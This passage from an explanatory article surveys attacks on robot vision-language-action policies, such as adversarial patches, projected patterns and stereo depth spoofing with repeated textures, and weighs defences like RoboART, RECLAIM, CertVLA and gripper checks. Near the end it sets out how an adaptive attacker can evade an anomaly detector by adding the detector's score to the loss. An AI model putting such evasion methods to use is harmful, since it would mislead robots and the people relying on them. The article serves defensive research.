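With $q = 0.1$, $\sigma = 10$ cm and $w_2 = 0.5$, the error is 5 square centimetres, and training can remove it only by reducing $w_2$ to zero. In this simple model, moving the bowl in a tenth of the demonstrations is enough to do that. A real network might learn to ignore bowls and still reach for checkerboards, so the decoys need to include many kinds of pattern.

Nobody can film every variation, so developers need to know which ones a policy handles badly. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, built a system called RoboART that predicts this without running the robot in each new condition. An image generator edits photographs from the start of ordinary attempts, for example to turn the table blue or add a rubbish bin. RoboART then measures how far each edited image $o$ is from the nearest training image $o_i$ in the policy's own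 internal representation $\phi$:

$$s(o) = \min_i\,\big[1-\cos\big(\phi(o),\phi(o_i)\big)\big]$$

In practice, RoboART averages over several near neighbours. An image counts as an anomaly if $s$ exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it matches the policy's ordinary failure rate. The predicted success rate in a new condition is the share of edited images below the threshold. The two diffusion policies they tested normally succeeded about 65% of the time, so about 35% of ordinary images counted as anomalies. If 80% of the blue-table images counted as anomalies, RoboART would predict a success rate of 20%.

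The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm, covering twelve changes to lighting, table colour, table height and surroundings. On average, the predictions were off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the success rate to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference.

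They then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance: blue light, a blue table and a changed table height. After retraining, one policy's success rate in these conditions was 2 to 7 times as high as before. It was also 2 to 5 times as high under other colours of light and table, which the new demonstrations did not include.

This is good evidence that targeted data helps, but Majumdar and colleagues don't compare it with the same amount of extra data from ordinary conditions. Success in ordinary conditions also improved, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training alone. None of the twelve changes was a misleading pattern, and no attacker was involved.

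RoboART could also miss a checkerboard because it looks for images that are unfamiliar to the policy. If the policy represents a high-contrast board much as it represents an object, the image may score as familiar even though the gripper would go to the board.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers compute disturbances against the policy while it learns:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta,s),a\big)$$

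The inner step finds the change $\delta$ that most harms the current policy, and the outer step adjusts the policy to withstand it. This takes a lot of computation because the inner step has to start again whenever the parameters $\theta$ change.

The defence in *Phantom Menace* uses the same name for a cheaper procedure. The researchers made 30% of the training data from images with simulated laser, projector, electromagnetic and ultrasound attacks, choosing the type and strength at random. They didn't recompute the attacks as the policy learned. These are OpenVLA's success rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, under medium-strength attacks:

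| Simulated attack | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.7 |
| Camera blur caused by ultrasound | 0.1 | 44.4 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 24.4 | 68.2 |
| Projected picture | 42.5 | 45.2 |

The training helped a lot against blur and stripes but hardly at all against projection, the closest of these attacks to a projected checkerboard. On the long tasks, success under projection fell slightly, from 14.0% to 11.8%. The other three policies already did well under simulated projection but almost always failed under a real projector, so the simulation can't show whether the training would help them. The tests used the same kinds of attack as the training, and nobody searched for new attack settings against the retrained policies.

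*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) fine-tunes only the policy's image encoder, so that an image produces nearly the same features with or without an adversarial patch. If this works, the patch should have little effect on the rest of the policy. An adaptive attacker would compute a new patch against the fine-tuned encoder.

### Removing distractions from the image

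Editing a policy's camera images can also protect it, without changing its parameters. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) describes a method called BYOVLA that does this. It uses a vision-language model to find image regions that don't matter for the task, checks how strongly each one affects the policy's movements, and edits the ones the policy is sensitive to.

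*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses the instruction to decide what to keep in the image. For "put spoon on towel", it keeps the spoon, the towel and the robot. A segmentation network outlines everything that matches one of these names or a name on a list of possible distractors, such as forks and spatulas. A second network then paints background over the distractors.

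The segmentation network can mistake a spatula for a spoon, so the filter compares the network's confidence in the two labels. In the researchers' example, the network is 60% confident that a spatula is a spoon and 90% confident that it is a spatula. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives −0.3, which counts against keeping the spatula as a candidate, so the real spoon is chosen.

Song and colleagues' filter removes distractors from the image and fills the gaps with realistic background. With 18 distractors that resembled the spoon, it raised π0's success rate from 43.0% to 77.5% over 200 simulated attempts. When they filled the gaps with an average colour instead, the rate was only 56.5%. They suggest that the unnatural edges act like adversarial patches. If so, a filter that blanks out a checkerboard could leave a new misleading shape.

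The filter can also make performance worse, as it did when the robot had to put a carrot on a plate. Song and colleagues think the other objects may have helped the policy orient itself in the scene, or the painted background may have contained errors.

A checkerboard would get past this filter unless somebody had put it on the list of distractors. A pattern that appeared after the first image could also get through, because the filter outlines and paints only once, at the start, and then reuses the result. Reusing it saves time, since the first image takes almost five seconds while each later decision takes 421 milliseconds, compared with 317 without the filter. The tests included only ordinary objects. An adaptive attacker could also try to mislead the segmentation network, for example into outlining the checkerboard as a spoon.

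### Using the policy's attention to find a patch

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) needs no list because it looks for places that hold the policy's attention for a long time. The gripper also attracts attention, so the method calculates where the arm should appear in the image and gives that area less weight. It then tries nine edits on each remaining suspicious region, including blurring it, greying it out and filling it in from its surroundings. It favours edits that draw attention away from the region and make the policy more certain of its next movement. The chosen edit stays in place for up to 20 movements before the method searches again.

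The main test used Wang and colleagues' largest-error patch against OpenVLA in simulation, with 240 attempts for each kind of patch and 80 with no patch.

| Patch in the image | Success without defence (%) | Success with RECLAIM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75 | 67.50 |
| Plain grey | 67.92 | 59.17 |
| Optimised patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.58 | 61.25 |
| Optimised patch | 0.00 | 52.92 |

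RECLAIM recovered about three quarters of the lost performance. PAD, a patch remover designed for image recognition, reached 40.83%. However, RECLAIM lowered success by more than 8 percentage points with the two harmless patches, which barely affected the policy on its own. Most of this loss came from the long tasks. Without any patch, RECLAIM lowered success on those tasks from 50% to 30%. That is a difference of only 4 attempts out of 20, but the drops were similar with the harmless patches, each tested over 60 attempts.

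The average decision time roughly doubled, from 265 to 549 milliseconds, but each full search took almost six seconds. A simulated scene can be paused during the search, but a target on a conveyor belt would have moved on before it finished.

The gains also depended on the attack and the policy. Against Wang and colleagues' wrong-direction patch, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate from 8.75% to 38.33%. With NORA, another VLA, it made little difference against the largest-error attack, raising success from 37.08% to 40.12%.

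Zhu and colleagues computed all their patches before applying the defence. An adaptive attacker could look for a patch that changes the robot's movement without attracting much attention. This seems feasible, because Lu, Yu and colleagues' transferable patches worked almost as well without the part of the loss that drew attention to them. Those patches might still have attracted attention for other reasons, so only a new attack on RECLAIM could show whether it would work.

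### Masking with a mathematical guarantee

Some of the researchers who made those transferable patches have also developed a defence that doesn't need to find the patch. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, cover different parts of the image with $K$ square masks and compare the resulting movements. They space the masks so that at least one of them completely covers any patch up to a set size, wherever it is. For masks $M$ pixels wide, placed every $m$ pixels, the largest patch they can guarantee to cover has a side of

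$$P = M - m + 1$$

The method first applies one mask, $i$, and obtains a movement $A_i$. It then adds each possible second mask $j$ and obtains $A_{ij}$. If $A_i$ is close to every $A_{ij}$, the robot carries out $A_i$. One of the second masks must have hidden the whole patch, so $A_i$ is close to a movement that the patch could not have influenced.

This argument holds for any pattern inside the patch, including one from an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. If no mask passes the test, the robot makes the best available movement without a guarantee.

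Lu and colleagues used attack-free attempts to calibrate how close the movements must be. They chose a tolerance under which at least half of new attack-free attempts should pass at every step. A looser tolerance would let more attempts pass but would weaken the guarantee.

A certified movement is guaranteed only to be close to what the policy would have done with part of the image covered. If covering the patch also covers the mug, that movement may be useless. The robot is therefore guaranteed to complete the task only if movements this close to the predictions from the covered images are good enough to do so.

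The other limit is patch size. Lu and colleagues tested a patch size of 38 pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide that shows one metre of table, such a patch would be about 17 centimetres wide, smaller than the 25-centimetre patch in *One Patch, Many Policies*. With the wrist camera from the earlier example, 38 pixels cover only about 5 centimetres at a distance of 25 centimetres. A checkerboard could therefore be within the tested size at the start of a reach and exceed it by the end.

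The method also requires many predictions. With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, accepting the first candidate takes 65 masked predictions for a single decision. The worst case takes $64 + 64^2 = 4{,}160$, although the method saves time by dropping a candidate at the first disagreement.

In simulated patch attacks, π0.5 with the defence completed 90.75% of its attempts and had a guarantee at every step in 76.5%. For π0, the figures were 83.5% and 61.75%. The test on a real robot had only ten trials per condition. π0.5 succeeded in 9 trials without a patch, 4 with a patch, and 6 with both the patch and the defence. Only 3 of those 6 had a guarantee at every step. The increase from 4 to 6 could easily be chance, so the proof is currently stronger evidence for the defence than the robot results are.

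### What depth can rule out

A flat pattern has no height, so measuring depth should expose it. A robot could be programmed not to grasp anything that rises less than a centimetre above the table, but then it couldn't pick up a coin or a playing card. Depth helped in Li and colleagues' photograph test, where PointVLA ignored the picture of detergent that DexVLA kept trying to grasp. However, the photograph was ordinary, and nobody tried to fool the depth sensor.

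Many robots measure depth with a stereo camera, which takes two images from lenses a distance $B$ apart. The camera looks for each point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift, the disparity $d$, gives the distance to the point:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 700$ and $B = 0.1$ metres, a disparity of 70 pixels means the point is 1 metre away. If the camera matches the wrong points and the disparity is off by 10 pixels, the calculated distance is 0.875 or 1.17 metres.

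Repeated patterns invite this mistake because one stripe looks much like the next. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the problem with a cost $C(x,d)$, which measures how poorly pixel $x$ matches the pixel in the other image at disparity $d$. If the pattern repeats every $u$ pixels, then for any whole number $n$

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+nu)$$

and several distances fit about equally well. The possible error depends on the spacing of the pattern. If it repeats every $p$ metres on a surface facing the camera, then $u = fp/Z$, and a match that is off by $n$ repeats gives a false distance of

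$$Z' = Z\,\frac{B}{B+np}$$

In the example above, stripes that repeat every 1.4 centimetres cause the 10-pixel error. A checkerboard repeats every two squares along a row, so one with 2.5-centimetre squares repeats every 5 centimetres. A camera one metre above the table could then measure the board as only 67 centimetres away, as if it were the top of a block 33 centimetres tall. The board would pass the depth check meant to reject it. The false height could also mislead Morrison and colleagues' depth-only network.

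Repeated textures do not always cause a wrong match. In a test reported in *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simply repeated texture appeared to be 7.1 metres away when it was 7 metres away. One likely reason is that the border of a patch matches properly at only one disparity, which helps the software choose correctly. Arranging the repeated textures in a grid with regular gaps made the attack much more effective. These grid patches also misled a commercial Intel RealSense depth camera in real conditions.

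An attacker may not need to compute a patch pixel by pixel. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) identifies three useful traits for a patch: many gaps, repeated blocks and sharp textures. The researchers designed patches by rule from these traits and tested them with stereo cameras on a small ground vehicle.

The University of Florida study of stripes found the same weakness across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The system behind the car underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger automatic braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause such errors without an attacker.

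Rampazzi's team also developed defences for both conventional algorithms and AI models. For conventional algorithms, they added software that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from choosing the wrong match. For AI models, they changed the model instead of just training it on more examples. They tested both defences in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the university's announcement gives no error rates and doesn't mention an attacker who designs patterns to evade the new software.

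Depth errors can also hide a real object. The textures in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) make an object blend into the background in a stereo depth map. A similar texture could make a mug on a robot's table seem flat, so the depth check would reject the mug.

These experiments measured distance estimates, mostly for vehicles, so they don't show that a gripper would go to a striped sheet. PointVLA also got its point cloud from a different kind of sensor, the RealSense L515. It measures distance with laser light instead of matching two images, so repeated stripes wouldn't cause this error.

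### When an attacker can change both colour and depth

A network that receives depth data can still give a high score to a false target. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* demonstrates this with patterns that, like the colour-only patterns described earlier, are meant to protect human hands. The researchers computed a colour pattern and a depth pattern together to raise the grasp-quality scores inside both, and tested the patterns on five grasping networks.

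Networks trained on single objects gave high scores to between 70.1% and 97.2% of the pattern's pixels, and networks trained on cluttered scenes gave high scores to between 85.7% and 97.6%. In the moving-hand test used in the colour-only study, a real arm responded correctly in 21 of 25 attempts with the basic pattern and in 23 of 25 when the software also adapted the pattern to the hand.

These patterns are a much stronger test than a printed sheet because software wrote false values directly into the depth image. Ink can alter depth readings only indirectly, by confusing a stereo camera. The paper doesn't include the most useful comparison for the checkerboard case, which would keep the colour pattern but leave the depth image unchanged, so that the network would have accurate depth data for the flat surface. A separate height check would be safer than relying on the network to learn one,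 but it too would fail against an attacker who could rewrite the depth data.

### Checks while the robot is moving

The remaining checks look for signs of a bad grasp, whatever caused it. The examples below are calculations, not results from robot trials.

One option is to compare where two cameras locate the target. This could expose a patch that affects only one image, such as the sticker on the gripper that Tae and Lee propose. A printed board on the table would pass this check because both cameras see it in the same place, so the system needs to use the two views to check whether the board is flat.

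Suppose the software maps both images onto the surface of the table. A point at height $h$, seen by a camera at height $H$ from a horizontal distance $r$, then appears too far from the camera by

$$\frac{rh}{H-h}$$

With a camera 1 metre high and half a metre to one side, the rim of a mug 10 centimetres tall shifts by 5.6 centimetres. A second camera on the opposite side shifts it equally far the other way, so the two views of the rim are 11 centimetres apart, while the two views of a flat board coincide. Repeated squares are less of a problem here than in stereo matching, because the software checks for a match only at table height instead of searching for the best distance. An attacker could get around the check by putting the board on a low box, but the gripper would then at least meet a solid object.

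Adding cameras alone doesn't provide this protection. In *Phantom Menace*, a real projector still made policies with several cameras fail, and nothing required those policies to compare the views before moving.

The gripper provides another check. If a mug's handle is 12 millimetres thick, the fingers should stop about that far apart and register some force. If they close on a printed sheet, they meet almost completely or press against the table. The robot would detect the mistake only after reaching for the sheet, but it could open its gripper before continuing the task. A width sensor could have detected Tae and Lee's "phantom grasps" early. It wouldn't detect a grasp of the wrong can, because that would also keep the fingers apart.

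A third possible check is a limit on failed grasps, which would stop a robot from repeatedly trying to pick up a photograph, as DexVLA did. The right limit depends on how often the robot fails at real objects. If each attempt succeeds with probability $k$, independently of the others, a robot that stops after $n$ failures wrongly gives up on a real object with probability $(1-k)^n$. With a limit of three, the probability is 2.7% for a robot that succeeds 70% of the time and 34% for one that succeeds 30% of the time. After reaching the limit, the robot needs another response, such as looking from a different angle or asking a person for help, or it may return to the same picture.

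An anomaly detector could stop the arm before it reaches the board. RoboART includes one, but Majumdar and colleagues used it to forecast success rates, not to supervise a moving robot. Its threshold would suit that job poorly because it would flag about a third of ordinary images. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unusual scenes.

CertVLA's test could also serve as an alarm, since it identifies each movement that lacks a guarantee. In the real trials, however, half of the successful attempts with the defence included at least one such movement, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would not have completed them.

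An adaptive attacker can try to avoid an anomaly detector by adding its score to the loss. If $\mathcal{L}$ rewards movement towards the pattern $p$, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p) + \lambda\,s(o_p)$$

where $o_p$ is the image with the pattern in it and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about looking normal. A pattern that satisfies both terms would attract the gripper without triggering the alarm. The gripper's width is harder to fake this way, because it depends on what is between the fingers and not on what the camera sees. But an attacker who only wants to stop work doesn't need to avoid any of these alarms. A sheet of paper that makes the robot halt and call for help each time has already done its job.
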